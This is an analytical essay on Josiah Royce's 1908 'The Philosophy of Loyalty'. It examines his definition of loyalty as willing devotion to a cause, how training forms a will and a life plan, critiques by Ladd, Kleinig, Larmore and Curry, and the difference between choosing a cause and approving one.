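# Royce on Loyalty as Willing Devotion to a Chosen Cause

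## What Royce meant by loyalty

In *The Philosophy of Loyalty*, the American philosopher Josiah Royce (1908) defined loyalty as "the willing and practical and thoroughgoing devotion of a person to a cause". This is stricter than the everyday sense of sticking by a person, a group or a country when leaving would be easier. Royce put loyalty at the centre of ethics, arguing that justice, charity, industry and wisdom can be defined in terms of it. He thought that people need such devotion if their lives are to have any settled direction, and he offered a rule for telling which causes deserve it.

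Royce (1855–1916) grew up in Grass Valley, a remote mining town in California, where his mother ran a primary school. He took a classics degree at the University of California, studied in Germany for a year and in 1878 earned one of the first four doctorates that Johns Hopkins awarded, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Josiah Royce (1855—1916)*. In 1882 he left a post at Berkeley to replace William James at Harvard for one year at half of James's salary, and he stayed at Harvard for the rest of his career. He became, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Josiah Royce* (2004), "the leading American proponent of absolute idealism", the view that a single all-encompassing mind unites everything people experience as separate. He was known mostly for that metaphysics. When he turned to loyalty he was in his fifties and had published no general statement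 of his ethics since 1885.

The book grew out of a summer ethics course for teachers that Royce gave at Harvard in 1906 and 1907. He tried out parts of it on audiences in Illinois and elsewhere, then rewrote it as eight public lectures, which he delivered at the Lowell Institute in Boston in November and December 1907. Macmillan published them in March 1908. They still read like speech, because Royce repeats himself, answers people who have argued with him, and puts off difficulties to a later evening. The Spectator's review, *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908), admired the book's freshness but found gaps in the argument and "rhetoric at times in place of reasoning", which is a reason not to read too much into his exact wording.

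Royce took his title from a book he had read early that summer, *The Philosophy of War* by Rudolf Steinmetz, an ethnologist in The Hague. Steinmetz held that war gives people such a notable opportunity for loyal devotion that civilisation would lose one of its greatest goods by abolishing it. Royce agreed with him only about the importance of loyalty. He told his audience that part of his task was to break up the "ancient and disastrous association" between loyalty and war. But his first two lectures rely on the patriot, the martyr, the knight and the Japanese samurai, and at the start of the third he conceded that his examples might have made loyalty look too warlike.

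### The definition

According to Royce, a person is loyal when he has a cause, devotes himself to it willingly and thoroughly, and expresses that devotion in steady practical service. Royce calls this definition preliminary and admits that it raises problems about loyalty without solving them.

Royce gives the example of the captain of a sinking ship. After the disaster, the captain works steadily for his ship and for the rescue of everyone aboard until he can do nothing more. He is therefore the last to leave, and he is ready to go down with the ship if he must. His cause is the service that his office requires.

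Changing the details of the captain's case shows what loyalty requires. A captain who adores his ship but only stands weeping at the rail serves nothing, and Royce is firm that affection may accompany loyalty but can never amount to it. A captain who gets everyone into the boats only because he dreads the official inquiry does what a loyal captain would do, but not willingly. One who stays aboard because he wants a hero's obituary is working for himself and has no cause in Royce's sense. One who works hard for an hour and then takes a place that a passenger needed has served a cause, but not thoroughly.

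For Royce, service is willing when the loyal person chooses the cause or at least approves of it. This does not mean doing as one likes, because he says loyalty is impossible without self-control. The loyal captain of a sinking ship, for example, has an ordinary desire to live and has to restrain it. He looks to his cause rather than his impulses to learn what to do next.

"Thoroughgoing" is harder to interpret. Royce says that the loyal person is ready to live or die as the cause directs, and if this is taken literally, few people are loyal. But his later examples are more ordinary. Someone who takes children on a day trip can be as genuinely loyal as the captain, since danger is everywhere and that person is responsible for the children's lives. A letter carrier or a housemaid may lead as complete a life of loyalty as a knight. These cases matter because Royce's whole argument depends on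 loyalty being open to everyone. Thoroughness therefore seems to mean giving everything the service really requires, which for most services does not include one's life.

Royce came to think that the example of the captain could also mislead. Because ships have rules, it suggests that a loyal person simply carries out duties set by an established routine. So he added a story he had used in his classes for years. In January 1642 King Charles I came to the House of Commons with soldiers, left them at the doors, and asked the Speaker whether he could see certain members whom the king meant to arrest. No precedent covered the situation. The Speaker fell on his knee and replied that, as Speaker, he had neither eyes to see nor tongue to speak except as the House commanded. Royce admired the answer's mixture of humility and defiance, and above all that the Speaker had to invent it, although it was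 perfectly in line with old custom. Elsewhere Royce writes that the cause tells the loyal man what to do and he does it. On its own, that sentence would fit a sentry with written orders, but the Speaker had to work out for himself what his office required.

### What can be a cause

Royce uses "cause" much more broadly than a campaigner would. A friendship, a family, a state, a profession or a promise can be a cause. He develops the features they share over the first two lectures.

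Two of these features concern the loyal person's outlook. She takes a personal interest in the cause and loves it, and she believes it has a worth of its own, which it would keep even if she gained nothing from it or died. Without that belief, loyalty would be hard to tell from a private taste, and nobody would have a reason to die for the cause. She must also love the cause, because she could believe in its worth and still not care about it. Royce says only that she believes in this independent worth, so she can be loyal even if she is wrong about it.

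The remaining features belong to the cause itself. It has to be social, meaning that it concerns other people and that whoever serves it has at least possible fellow-servants. It also has to be larger than the private self, although it may include that self, as a country includes each of its citizens. Royce calls such a cause "superpersonal", meaning that it joins several people into a unity that is more than a list of them. He says nobody can be loyal to a mere abstraction, or to separate individuals considered merely as a collection. A scientist working alone can still have such a cause, because other people are engaged in the same search for truth.

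Royce therefore holds that one can love an individual but can be loyal only to a tie, and to individuals only through that tie. Loyal lovers are loyal to the union between them, which he takes to be more than either of them and more than the two counted separately. Love for a person falls short of loyalty in two ways. It may remain a feeling that never leads to service, and it is directed at a person, whereas loyalty needs a bond that both people share. A fan who adores a singer from the back row can love her, but they do not yet share a bond that the fan could serve.

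Royce holds that a wife is loyal to her husband through their marriage. Loyalty to the marriage can therefore lead one partner to oppose what the other wants, though Royce does not spell this out in these lectures. A wife who refuses to help her husband hide a gambling debt from the family, for example, may be serving the marriage better than he is, and on Royce's account she would be loyal to him in refusing.

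### Loyalty before the question of good causes

Royce's definition does not require the cause to be good. He admits at once that people have been loyal to bad causes, and he postpones the test of a good cause to his third lecture. To tell a man that he ought to serve a particular cause, he reasons, one must know which causes deserve service and why the man owes it. That would take a whole system of morals, which he has not yet developed. So he begins with what he calls a lower view, asking what a person gains by being loyal, whatever the cause.

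Royce thinks loyalty greatly benefits the loyal person. She hesitates less, because the cause settles much of what she should do. Her life has a centre and some stability. Above all, she has an answer to questions that Royce thinks everyone asks, more or less vaguely: what am I living for, and why does anybody need me? He calls loyalty the chief moral good in the loyal person's life, even when the cause is unworthy. He compares it to love, which may be good for the lover even when the beloved does not deserve it.

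His best argument for this compares the loyal with people who pursue power. Power depends on luck. The desire for it grows with success, so the powerful never feel they have enough, and the more they control, the more enemies they meet. The loyal also depend on luck, and their tasks may also be endless, but they have accepted this in advance because they never staked the worth of their lives on private success. Royce says Napoleon's soldiers reached their goal when they died in his service, while Napoleon outlived them and failed.

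The comparison makes a persuasive case that a devoted person is harder to disappoint, but it is much less persuasive as a verdict on the soldiers. They succeeded by the measure they had adopted, though their widows might have used a different one. Royce has no other measure to offer at this stage, because he has agreed to leave aside whether Napoleon was worth dying for.

A young man in an earlier audience, the son of a Russian immigrant, told Royce that loyalty had been one of humanity's most disastrous weaknesses and the chief tool of tyrants, and that the world should be done with it. Royce answered that the young man was plainly loyal himself, to the cause of the oppressed. This fits Royce's definition, since the young man had a social cause and spoke like someone devoted to it. But if a heartfelt attack on loyalty counts as loyalty, the term covers almost every committed person, and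 the thesis that everyone needs loyalty moves closer to the weaker claim that everyone needs something to care about beyond themselves.

Later philosophers have continued to disagree about whether loyalty has any value apart from its object. In *Loyalty and Virtues* (1992), the philosopher R. E. Ewin imagined a Nazi who believes all of his party's doctrines but betrays it for private gain. Other Nazis will think him disloyal, and so will the party's enemies, who would be foolish to trust him if he joined them. His disloyalty is a failing, though he has many worse ones. Ewin concluded that loyalty has a core value but is not a virtue, because virtues involve a capacity for good judgement and loyalty requires people to suspend some of theirs. This partly supports Royce, since something in the attitude does seem to matter whatever its object. But Ewin's example concerns a person's reliability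 to others, whereas Royce claimed that loyalty is good for the loyal person.

### Ladd's objection

The best-known challenge to Royce's definition came from John Ladd, a philosopher at Brown University, who wrote the article on loyalty for the 1967 *Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. His model of loyalty is a subject who devotes himself whole-heartedly to his duties to his lord. In the passages that Ewin quotes, Ladd says that loyalty demands what is morally due to its object, that people's roles define what is due, and that the object is a person or a group of persons. According to EncycloReader's summary of the article, Ladd argued against Royce that the objects of loyalty are interpersonal, and neither impersonal nor "suprapersonal". He also attributed the neglect of loyalty as a topic partly to its link with idealist metaphysics, which he considered obsolete. On this view, the two lovers can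 be loyal only to each other, because there is no union over and above them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty*, by the philosopher John Kleinig, records another argument from those who side with Ladd. They reply that people need not speak of loyalty to causes or principles, because English already has "commitment" and "devotion" for that, and "integrity" for someone who keeps to principles. Marcia Baron took Ladd's side in 1984. Milton Konvitz had taken the other in 1973, holding that almost anything to which the heart can attach itself may become an object of loyalty. Kleinig leans towards Ladd. He argues that loyalties to people and groups are psychologically more powerful, and that their particular function is to keep an association going when its members' short-term interests would pull them out of it.

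Much of this criticism does not apply to Royce, who had ruled out loyalty to impersonal abstractions and whose causes are ties among people. Kleinig likewise observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that even the "cause" in Royce's definition turns out to be devotion to a community. Ladd allows that a group can be the object of loyalty, so families and countries are proper objects on both accounts. Ladd and Royce still disagree about whether the tie is anything more than the people it joins.

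On that narrower question, Royce has the stronger position in some cases. A teacher may be loyal to a school for forty years, while every pupil and colleague she began with leaves. It is hard to restate her loyalty as loyalty to certain persons, and this point doesn't depend on idealist metaphysics. The search for truth is a weaker case, because the people devoted to it are mostly strangers to one another and "devotion" describes their attitude as well as "loyalty" does. If Ladd is right about that case, Royce would need a different word for the attitude, but his account of it could stand.

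The moral half of Ladd's definition is harder to defend. Because he ties loyalty to what is morally due, Ladd has to say that "a loyal Nazi is a contradiction in terms". Ewin replies that if everybody can recognise a turncoat Nazi as disloyal, other Nazis must be capable of loyalty. He adds that the definition is circular, because loyalty partly determines what a person owes and so cannot be explained by what he owes. Both points support Royce's decision to define loyalty before asking which causes deserve it.

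### A rival definition

Unlike Royce, Kleinig (2026) places perseverance in an association at the centre of loyalty, with close friendship as the model case. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Loyalty*, revised on April 29, 2026, offers a working definition of loyalty as a practical disposition to persist in an attachment to an association that one values for its own sake. Persisting involves a commitment, which may require sacrifice, to secure the association's interests or at least not to jeopardise them. Kleinig notes that the association need not actually be valuable, though it is usually one that people identify with and call "mine" or "ours".

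Kleinig and Royce agree that conduct, more than strength of feeling, is the test of loyalty, but they differ over how much of a life it takes up. For Kleinig, a friend who gets out of bed at two in the morning to fetch someone whose car has broken down is loyal enough. That friend can have a dozen such attachments, of different strengths, and give one precedence over another without betraying either. Royce asks for entire devotion, and hopes for a cause, or a system of causes, that can order everything a person does. Kleinig's definition describes more of what people ordinarily call loyalty, but Royce wanted an account of what could give a life its direction, and a readiness to help stranded friends, though admirable, does not do that.

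The two definitions also differ in that Royce's contains the word "willing" and Kleinig's does not. A devoted dog comes close to meeting Kleinig's definition, because it persists in its attachment, sometimes despite great harm to itself. Kleinig treats canine loyalty as a limited kind, citing George Fletcher's argument that a dog cannot betray anyone. If it abandons the door for a burglar's steak, its training was inadequate. Royce's definition excludes the dog more directly, because it requires a cause that the loyal person has accepted as his own, as the Speaker had accepted his office from the House.

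## How training gives a person a will and a plan of life

In Royce's definition, a loyal person accepts a cause by his own will. But Royce doesn't believe that people are born with a will that can do this. He argues in his first lecture that they have to acquire one with the help of other people, which makes it hard to see how it could be their own. He answers this problem there and develops the answer in the fourth lecture, on conscience, and the sixth, on training.

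### The paradox of the will

Everybody first learns right and wrong from other people, such as parents, teachers, playmates and perhaps a church. At that stage the moral law is an outside force that threatens and restrains. Later a person may stop asking where she learned a rule and ask what reason she can give herself for following it. Royce thinks a merely external authority, such as her father, cannot show her why an act is right, and that only her own will, calmly and clearly understood, can do so.

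He identifies this with what Immanuel Kant called autonomy, the self-direction of a rational will. He counts Socrates, Plato and Aristotle among the principle's supporters, and even Augustine, who taught people to surrender their wills to God. As Royce reads him, Augustine's reason was that God made human wills restless until they are in harmony with his own, so the reason for surrendering the will still lies in the will itself.

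A person should look inside herself to find out what she wills, but Royce thinks she will find nothing definite there. He says that he is by nature only a "meeting place of countless streams of ancestral tendency". He wants to eat, run, fight, love and be more or less reasonable, among other things, and none of these wants is always present.

Royce rejects the objection that everybody always wants pleasure and relief from pain. He says that a thirsty man in the desert longs for water, and that pleasure usually comes when an instinct is satisfied. He adds that even if people did want only pleasure, they still would not know what to do, because no art is harder than pleasure-seeking. His argument depends more on this last point than on the psychology of thirst, since he needs to show only that no natural desire is specific enough to yield a plan, and the wish to be happy is especially vague.

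The paradox is that only I can justify my plan of life to myself, yet I could never find such a plan on my own. These claims contradict each other only if a plan must have the same source as its justification. A person might take a plan from others and then find, on reflection, that she can endorse it. Royce agrees, but he thinks this is harder than it sounds.

### One life through the circle

Royce thinks that people get their first plans of life by imitating the models around them, and that imitation first brings some order to their instincts. Suppose a girl called Clara grows up above her parents' bakery. As a baby she wants milk, warmth and company, in no fixed order. Then she begins to copy words, then table manners, then the way her mother talks to customers, and by fourteen she can run the shop on a Saturday. If she went on to inherit the bakery, she would have a plan of a sort, though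 Royce would call it routine.

The same training also makes her difficult. She has learned to talk, so she argues. She has learned to charm customers and knows she does it better than her brother. She begins to want her own way before she knows what in particular she wants. Royce calls this self-will and regards it as a normal product of social training. "Teach men customs, and you equip them with weapons for expressing their own personalities," he told his audience.

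So Clara refuses the bakery. She doesn't know what she wants instead, so she asks an aunt, who suggests bookkeeping. The idea pleases her for a week and then annoys her, and she has learned only one more thing she doesn't want to do. She takes an office job anyway because people respect it, finds that it doesn't suit her, gives notice, and goes home to consult her feelings again. Royce describes this cycle, including the friend's unwelcome advice, and says that many people repeat it all their lives, finding no guidance within themselves and rebelling when they look to others for it.

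Then typhoid breaks out in the town. The hospital needs people who can keep records and talk to frightened families, and Clara goes to help for a fortnight and stays for years. She is as proud and quick-tongued as before, but these traits now have a use. She takes orders from the ward sister that she would never have taken from her father, and she doesn't feel she has lost an argument. The needs of the ward settle what she should do, and she finds that she wants to do it.

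Royce gives the example of a man whose country is in danger, and whose love of a fight fuses with his love of his countrymen into what people call the war-spirit. The man submits completely to his country's will and has never felt prouder of himself. Self-sacrifice seems to him to be self-expression. Royce calls this mood blood-thirsty and admits that it is never very clear or rational. He uses it because it is familiar and shows obedience and self-assertion becoming one thing.

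Royce began by asking what reason people can give themselves for their duty, but the patriot in his example has only lost the wish to ask. Although Royce says that the loyal have been free from moral doubts, no longer doubting a duty does not justify it. So far he has explained how a person might come to have a plan that feels like her own, but he has not shown that she is right to follow it. He knows this and insists that a cause must be "rational, worthy, and no object of a false devotion", though he leaves the test of worthiness for later.

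It is also doubtful that only a cause can break the circle. Clara might have grown tired of quarrelling, stayed at the office and become used to it. Royce would reply that she had found peace without finding anything to live for. That reply is reasonable, but it is a judgement about what counts as a solution, and nobody could establish it by observing how people settle down.

### The self as a planned life

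In his fourth lecture, Royce goes further and defines a person, or individual self, as "a human life lived according to a plan". He reasons that when someone asks a man who he is, the man names his deeds, his friends, the purposes he opposes, his family and his ideals, and so describes a set of purposes and how he has carried them out. Someone who lived purposelessly and passively would be an organism, and an interesting case for a psychologist, but would have no personality. Someone with many purposes that did not fit together would show "many fragmentary selves" but no single self.

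Royce's claim is about moral personality. As a claim about the number of human beings it would be absurd, since Clara is one woman throughout, with one body and one set of debts. Royce explains what moral personality adds through his account of conscience. Suppose that a judge's cause is his office. If he is inclined to decide in haste, he recalls that his ideal judge considers the whole law. If someone offers him a bribe, he rejects it because no judge could take one. This ideal is the judge's conscience, and he compares what he is about to do with it. A person without a plan can compare an impulse only with other impulses.

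The judge also shows how a plan can come from outside a person and still be his own. He learned his ideal from the traditions of the office, but Royce says he could have a judicial conscience of his own only after he had willingly adopted those traditions and come to think of his life in terms of them.

If adopting a cause takes a will, and only a cause gives a person a settled will, then nobody could adopt one. Royce does not state this difficulty, but he has an answer to it. He says that people who haven't found their cause are usually trying to find out who they are, and that this search is itself a kind of life-purpose, which already gives them a task and some unity. So Clara was already something of a self when she gave notice at the office, though it is a further question whether that was enough for real assent.

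For Royce, a person can have a plan of life without being able to state it. Many of the humblest loyal people could not explain what they live for, but they express it in what they do. The plan can also include more than one task. A person belongs to a family, a calling and a country, so her one cause can only be a system of causes.

### Whether a good life needs a plan

The most influential reader of Royce's definition was the American political philosopher John Rawls. In section 63 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he credited Royce with the idea that a person is a human life lived according to a plan, and adapted it to explain what is good for somebody. Roughly, a person's good consists in successfully carrying out a rational plan of life. A plan is rational if it satisfies the ordinary principles of rational choice, such as taking effective means to one's ends, and if the person would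 choose it from among the plans that satisfy those principles, with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. Rawls described a plan as a hierarchy with general aims at the top, whose details people fill in as the time comes.

Rawls kept Royce's idea of a plan of life but did not require the plan to serve a cause. He imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and he accepted that this man's good lies in a plan that gives the counting a central place. Royce could not have agreed, because nobody shares the task and it joins the man to nothing larger than himself. In Royce's terms, the man has no cause and hardly a plan.

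The American moral philosopher Charles Larmore attacked the idea of planning a life in a 1999 essay, "The Idea of a Life Plan", calling it "false to the human condition". Philosophical Disquisitions' *Once in a Lifetime* (2019) explains his two main arguments. The first is that we can't plan for some goods. A plan can leave room for some surprises, for instance by including marriage without specifying whom one will marry. But when a good takes someone completely by surprise, it changes what she was aiming at, and she can only adjust her plans afterwards. The second is that a person always plans with her current understanding of what is good for her, and experience will change this understanding. The blog's author, for example, wanted to be a neurosurgeon when he was twelve, but later realised that he was squeamish and that his hands shook.

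Larmore allows that plans for some years ahead are useful, and that a life needs some direction. He rejects only a single, stable plan for a whole life. In the last essay of *The Autonomy of Morality*, he argues that Rawls's theory of the good fails because it assumes that one ought to live by a plan. In *Plans, Open Future and the Prospects for a Good Life*, Steinfath (2023) similarly objects to the picture of the future as a realm people can plan and shape to suit their ends.

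The Australian philosopher Joe Mintoff (2009) replies that a life plan is a very large-scale intention, and that intentions are usually partial and open to revision. Somebody with a life plan treats the question of how to live as closed, but will reopen it if something important enough happens, so she can still meet surprises and change direction. Mintoff also thinks Larmore overrates surprise, because the good that someone discovers matters more than the delight of discovering it. A person who comes across philosophy or a new romantic love late in life may be sorry to learn of something she no longer has time to enjoy properly.

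Mintoff concedes that people can live well without a plan. An easy-going man may drift into a job, a marriage and a town that all happen to suit him. A woman who takes life as it comes may respond to events as gracefully as a good jazz musician. But Mintoff claims that the rest of us would be unwise to count on such luck or talent.

Mintoff also gives an example that supports Royce's idea of a system of causes. An athlete who swims, then cycles, then runs has done three things, but if she paces each so as to finish all three in a good time, she has done one thing, a triathlon. In the same way, he argues, someone with a career and a family can follow a single plan if she pursues each with the other in mind.

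Royce could meet Larmore's arguments better than Rawls can. Rawls's person surveys her options and selects a plan, whereas Royce's person cannot find a plan by looking within and comes across it in the world. Clara, for example, did not plan the typhoid. Royce and Larmore nearly agree about where a life's direction comes from, since both think the things that matter most come to people from outside what they had already worked out. Royce also addresses knowledge, holding that a conscience is as fallible as the choice of a cause and expecting both to grow with the person.

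Larmore and Royce disagree about what happens after that first surprise. Suppose that at fifty Clara takes up painting and finds that she loves it more than the hospital. Larmore would want her to let the discovery alter her aims. Royce would first want to know what would become of the ward, and whether she had been as devoted to it as she thought. He can fairly say that a life in which every new attraction may displace the last has no centre. It is harder to accept that the person living it is not one self. Mintoff's improviser has no plan, but her friends could easily say what she is like and what she would never do. Royce might answer that she must have a purpose she cannot put into words. But if he says this about everyone with a recognisable character, they all have plans, and the definition excludes hardly anyone.

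### A self that stays unfinished

Royce's definition is easier to accept on a milder reading. Seibert, in *Wandering, Crisis, and Loyalty* (2025), argues that Royce never expected people to become fully unified. In this view, the self is a task that a person works at all her life, always lacking part of what she is trying to be. Loyalty is a way of managing this condition by giving her competing impulses a common goal. It turns some of her conflicts into cooperation, but it cannot remove conflict from her life.

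Seibert's main argument rests on a letter in which Royce told a colleague, Frank Thilly, that his principle of loyalty concerned the very essence of self-consciousness. If so, and if self-consciousness always involves lack and conflict, then loyalty does too. Any unity a loyal person achieves is provisional, because it bears the marks of earlier struggles and may lead to new ones. If Clara's hospital closes, she does not go back to being the girl who quarrelled over the bakery, but she has to work out again what serving the sick requires of her.

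Seibert draws much of his support from Royce's other books, and parts of the first lecture on loyalty conflict with his reading. There, the patriot feels no conflict between outer and inner, and Royce says that loyalty solves the paradox. By the fourth lecture, Royce more cautiously says that people never completely unite their various loyalties, but that the loyal achieve enough of this union to understand the ideal and take it as their guide. He also treats selfhood as a matter of degree: you are one self "just in so far as" your life has one purpose running through it. Seibert's reading therefore fits the book as a whole better than its excited opening suggests. It also softens the verdict on Mintoff's improviser, who can be a self to a considerable degree.

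Seibert has a reservation about this picture because Royce, unlike William James, allows no "moral holidays", and the work of loyalty is strenuous and never stops. Seibert connects this with Royce's neglect of play. Royce discusses play almost entirely as something children do, although creative work at any age depends on being able to suspend one's purposes for a while.

### Training for loyalty

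In his sixth lecture, on training individuals for loyalty, Royce's most original point about childhood is that make-believe prepares children to be loyal. Children invent companions, worship heroes and imagine great enterprises, and so practise seeing people as more than creatures who eat, talk, buy and sell. They will need this ability later to be loyal to a family or a profession, which nobody can see or touch. Royce thinks that someone who was never fascinated by heroes as a child will be harder to fascinate with duty.

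Affection, obedience, patience and persistence also prepare the way, but Royce does not count them as loyalty. He thinks systematic loyalty begins no earlier than adolescence, and warns teachers not to awaken any particular loyalty before its basis exists. But he says they should respect the crude loyalties that children form for themselves. For example, schoolchildren have a code against telling tales, and Royce writes that an adult who makes a child inform on the others "outrages the embryonic conscience". He adds that children can tell whether adults are loyal to them long before they can say what their own duty is, so anyone who wants to teach loyalty has to show it.

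Royce observes that young people take to secret fraternities and college teams without much encouragement. He would not suppress these groups, but he opposes copying them in the lower schools because they come too early there and do harm. He blames the worst of college sports on newspapers and crowds that treat a game as a national event. He calls a coach who does not put fair play first "a traitor to our youth and to our nation". He also wants better public ceremonies and some form of public service that could do for young Americans what European nations thought the army did for theirs.

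Most of the training takes place in adult life, though. According to Royce, it depends on leaders, idealising the cause, and effort. He explains the first two by describing how people start a new club. The club needs a few eager, obstinate founders. But if the members think that the founders care only about their own importance, they call the club a fad and it collapses. So the founders have to present the club as something greater than anyone in it. They give it ceremonies, emblems and perhaps an air of mystery. They name it after some admired dead person, incorporate it so that it can own property, or use a "more or less conscious myth" to claim that it is ancient. Royce says that new religious sects grow in much the same way, and that universities keep the loyalty of their graduates by similar means.

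People can idealise a cause even more strongly after it fails. Royce points to the Irish and the Poles, who remained loyal to nations that no longer had states of their own. His greatest example is ancient Israel, whose tribes formed a single kingdom only briefly, under David and Solomon. The prophets hoped for the return of that kingdom, and Royce argues that their belief in the eventual triumph of righteousness, and later Christianity, grew out of this hope. When a cause has failed, its servants can no longer confuse it with its visible success. In grieving for it they feel how much they need it, and they imagine a future to work towards.

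Royce applies this to private life as well. In defeat and bereavement, people find out whether they had really given themselves to a cause or had only enjoyed the excitement. Royce says that someone who does not find the cause dearer in defeat has yet to learn what loyalty is. This seems too severe, since people sometimes learn from a defeat that they were wrong. But it gives Royce a further reply to Larmore, because it describes people who, after their plans collapsed, found a deeper purpose they had not foreseen.

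On effort, Royce says that "the art of giving is learned by giving," and he denies that anyone needs a war to learn it. Close friends can make a person narrow, so he also recommends finding leaders by watching loyal people everywhere, including humble neighbours, strangers and even opponents in a fight.

### Training and conditioning

Royce clearly wants training to be something other than conditioning, which produces a reliable response whether or not the person could ever see a reason for it. He says that a watch may be trustworthy, but that "trustworthy" fails to express the voluntary nature of loyalty, and that a dog's fidelity to its master is "only a pathetic hint" of loyalty. He holds that a conscience is not wholly innate, but that nobody could acquire one without an innate power to become reasonable. His advice about children supports this reading, since a teacher who only wanted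 reliable responses would have no reason to wait until adolescence, or to protect a code of honour that gets in the teacher's way.

The distinction is much less clear in Royce's account of clubs. The founders, he says, must be convinced or, at the worst, "capable of speaking as if they were convinced". The ceremonies and invented histories work on the members' feelings, and would do so as well for a swindle as for a hospital. Royce sees this, and says such devices may have profound significance if the organisation is "actually a fitting object of loyalty". So he judges the methods by the worth of the cause, but doesn't ask whether they leave the members able to decide for themselves if the cause deserves their loyalty.

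Royce begins to develop a better test in his first lecture, where he distinguishes how a person learned her duty from the reason she can now give herself for it. By that test, her upbringing counts as training if she can later ask why something is her duty and answer the question. Seibert finds a similar progression in Royce. A person may belong to a party or a church without asking whether she believes in what people say and do there, and she becomes an ethical agent in the full sense only when her devotion is reflective and critical.

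But Royce does not apply the test consistently, because he also admires loyal people whose cause has forbidden them to doubt. A club member who believes the invented history, and has learned to be ashamed of questioning it, could give a reason if asked, because the founders would have supplied one. Royce cannot distinguish her from the judge who has made the traditions of his office his own. He faces the same difficulty when someone has deliberately designed the whole devotion.

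### Loyalty and empire

The difference between training and conditioning matters most when one people sets out to train another. Tommy J. Curry's *Another white Man's Burden* (2018) argues that Royce believed in the superiority of the white races, and that imperial conquest explicitly shaped his ideas about race. On Curry's reading, Royce thought that American communities could be stable only if other peoples assimilated and gave up their cultural differences. The Josiah Royce Society awarded the book its 2020 prize, so Royce's admirers have not ignored this criticism.

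The race essays that Curry studies date from 1900 to 1908 (Harrelson, 2021, *White Imagination in Search of a Canon*), the years leading up to Royce's book on loyalty. In one of them, "Race Questions and Prejudices" (1906), Royce held up British rule in Jamaica as a model for the American South. He credited good order there to an administration that gave Black Jamaicans a place in the police and the civil service. This looks much like his method for training loyalty, which gives people leaders to follow and a share in a common service, but in Jamaica the British had brought the cause with them.

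Royce disdained segregation and rejected biological accounts of racial difference, and his defenders have taken this as evidence that he was progressive for his time. Harrelson reports Curry's reply that Royce started from the assumption that Anglo-American culture was superior. This is a good reply. People demand assimilation only from those they think capable of it, so someone who rejects biological racism may be more willing to demand it.

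His defenders have better evidence in the lectures themselves. Royce admires the Irish and the Poles for staying loyal to their nations under foreign rule, and he tells his listeners to honour loyal people, however remote the cause is from their own. He also praises what he calls provincialism, people's pride in their region's traditions and institutions, as a protection against centralised power. Anyone who held these views consistently would have to object when an empire tried to dissolve local loyalties. But Royce's model of healthy provincialism includes the Scotsman's love of his native province, which he lists among the things the British Empire has depended on, and he does not ask what the Empire did to provincial feeling elsewhere.

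Dwayne Tunstall, who challenged the picture of Royce as an anti-racist alongside Curry in 2009, thinks that keeping Royce's ethics while discarding his opinions about race ignores his tacit acceptance of British colonialism. *Is Royce's Philosophy of Loyalty Another white Man's Burden?* (2021) raises a related doubt. If someone wonders how wide a circle to keep, Royce might tell her that it depends on the community ideal that fosters her identity, but for marginalised peoples the answer is not so simple.

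None of this shows that a wish to spread loyalty leads to assimilation. Royce's principles would forbid a colonial official to destroy a loyalty that he recognised, but the official decides which loyalties to recognise. He might take a people's customs for mere habit, the kind Royce thinks everyone acquires by imitation before a cause awakens them. If so, he would see no loyalty to protect and could believe that he was giving them their first real cause.

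## What it takes to choose a cause, keep it and give it up

On Royce's definition, an official who brings a people a new cause cannot make them loyal to it unless they are willing. Royce briefly explains "willing" by saying that the cause belongs to the loyal man because his own will has assented to it. The man "chooses it, or, at all events, approves it". Choosing requires that people could have taken something else, but they can approve of what they already have and have never thought of doing without.

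Clara chose her cause. She turned down her parents' bakery, tried an office and then stayed at the hospital. Suppose her brother never considered any work but the bakery. He is proud of it and gets up at four every morning to keep the family in business. On a strong reading of Royce, assent means selecting a cause from live alternatives, which the brother has not done. On a weak reading, assent can mean approving of a cause one already has, so he may be as loyal as his sister.

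### Choosing and approving

Royce makes his strongest claims about choice when he answers people who think loyalty is slavish. He tells them that they really want nobody else to settle their special loyalty for them, and he grants this. In the third lecture he rejects the tradition that a man owes loyalty to whatever cause his station gives him, and the common-sense rule that people owe it to their native country and to no other. He says true loyalty includes some element of free choice. In the fifth lecture he says that a man who has not chosen for himself the cause he serves "is not yet come to his rational self".

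Elsewhere Royce requires less. The judge in his example learns the purpose of the office from its traditions and only has to adopt them willingly. Royce also says that family ties give people natural opportunities for loyalty, and that these ties become chosen loyalties so far as people deliberately choose or recognise them. Nobody picks her own parents, so recognising a tie must sometimes count as choosing it. A few pages later he says that no convention can fix a person's loyalty without her free consent. A person can consent to one proposal without having another to compare it with.

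One way to reconcile these passages is to say that loyalty requires at least approval, and that a better loyalty also involves choice. Royce encourages this reading when he says that "the higher types of loyalty" involve autonomous choice. But on the next page he writes that his loyalty "never is my mere fate, but is always also my choice", and "always" rules out a lower type without choice.

Royce's own argument also requires loyalty to involve more than approving of a cause. His third lecture offers a rule for choosing causes well, which is useless to people who cannot act on it. He says that if a man must simply be loyal to the cause that tradition sets before him, families at feud have no way out. A young man who heartily approves of his clan's feud meets the weaker requirement of approval, but the feud continues. To end it, he would need to be able to examine the feud and then serve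 his clan differently or leave it.

The strong reading, on which assent requires a range of real alternatives, cannot be right either, because it would limit loyalty mostly to people with money and education. Royce insists that a housemaid can be as loyal as a knight. He admits that fortune may leave someone very little choice of calling and that necessity may tie her to dull work, and he advises her to put whatever loyalty she can into it. When he says that housemaids live loyally "when they choose", the choice concerns how they take up their work, since they may have had little say in which work they got.

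A reading between the two fits more of what Royce says. The loyal person must be able to withhold her assent, but she need not have been offered a second cause. Royce tells the individualist that she can cut loose from all loyalty, and he says that nobody can force another person to be loyal, only show him opportunities. He also gives choice "a genuine even if limited part" in directing a person's loyalty. On this reading, Clara's brother is loyal if his approval could have gone the other way. If he would carry on exactly as before after learning that the family has been mixing chalk into the flour for twenty years, his approval never made any difference, and it is hard to see what he assented to.

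### Being fascinated

Royce holds that nobody can serve a cause merely by deciding to. The cause must come to a person from her social world as something she could actually do, and it must then stir her, please her and finally possess her. She can't produce this fascination at will, but her consent is still needed. Royce compares her to a magician who summons spirits and lets them take control of his fortunes. In the third lecture he compares the cause to divine grace, which on an older theology could not save a sinner by compulsion alone. Royce says the cause will possess him, "but not without my voluntary complicity".

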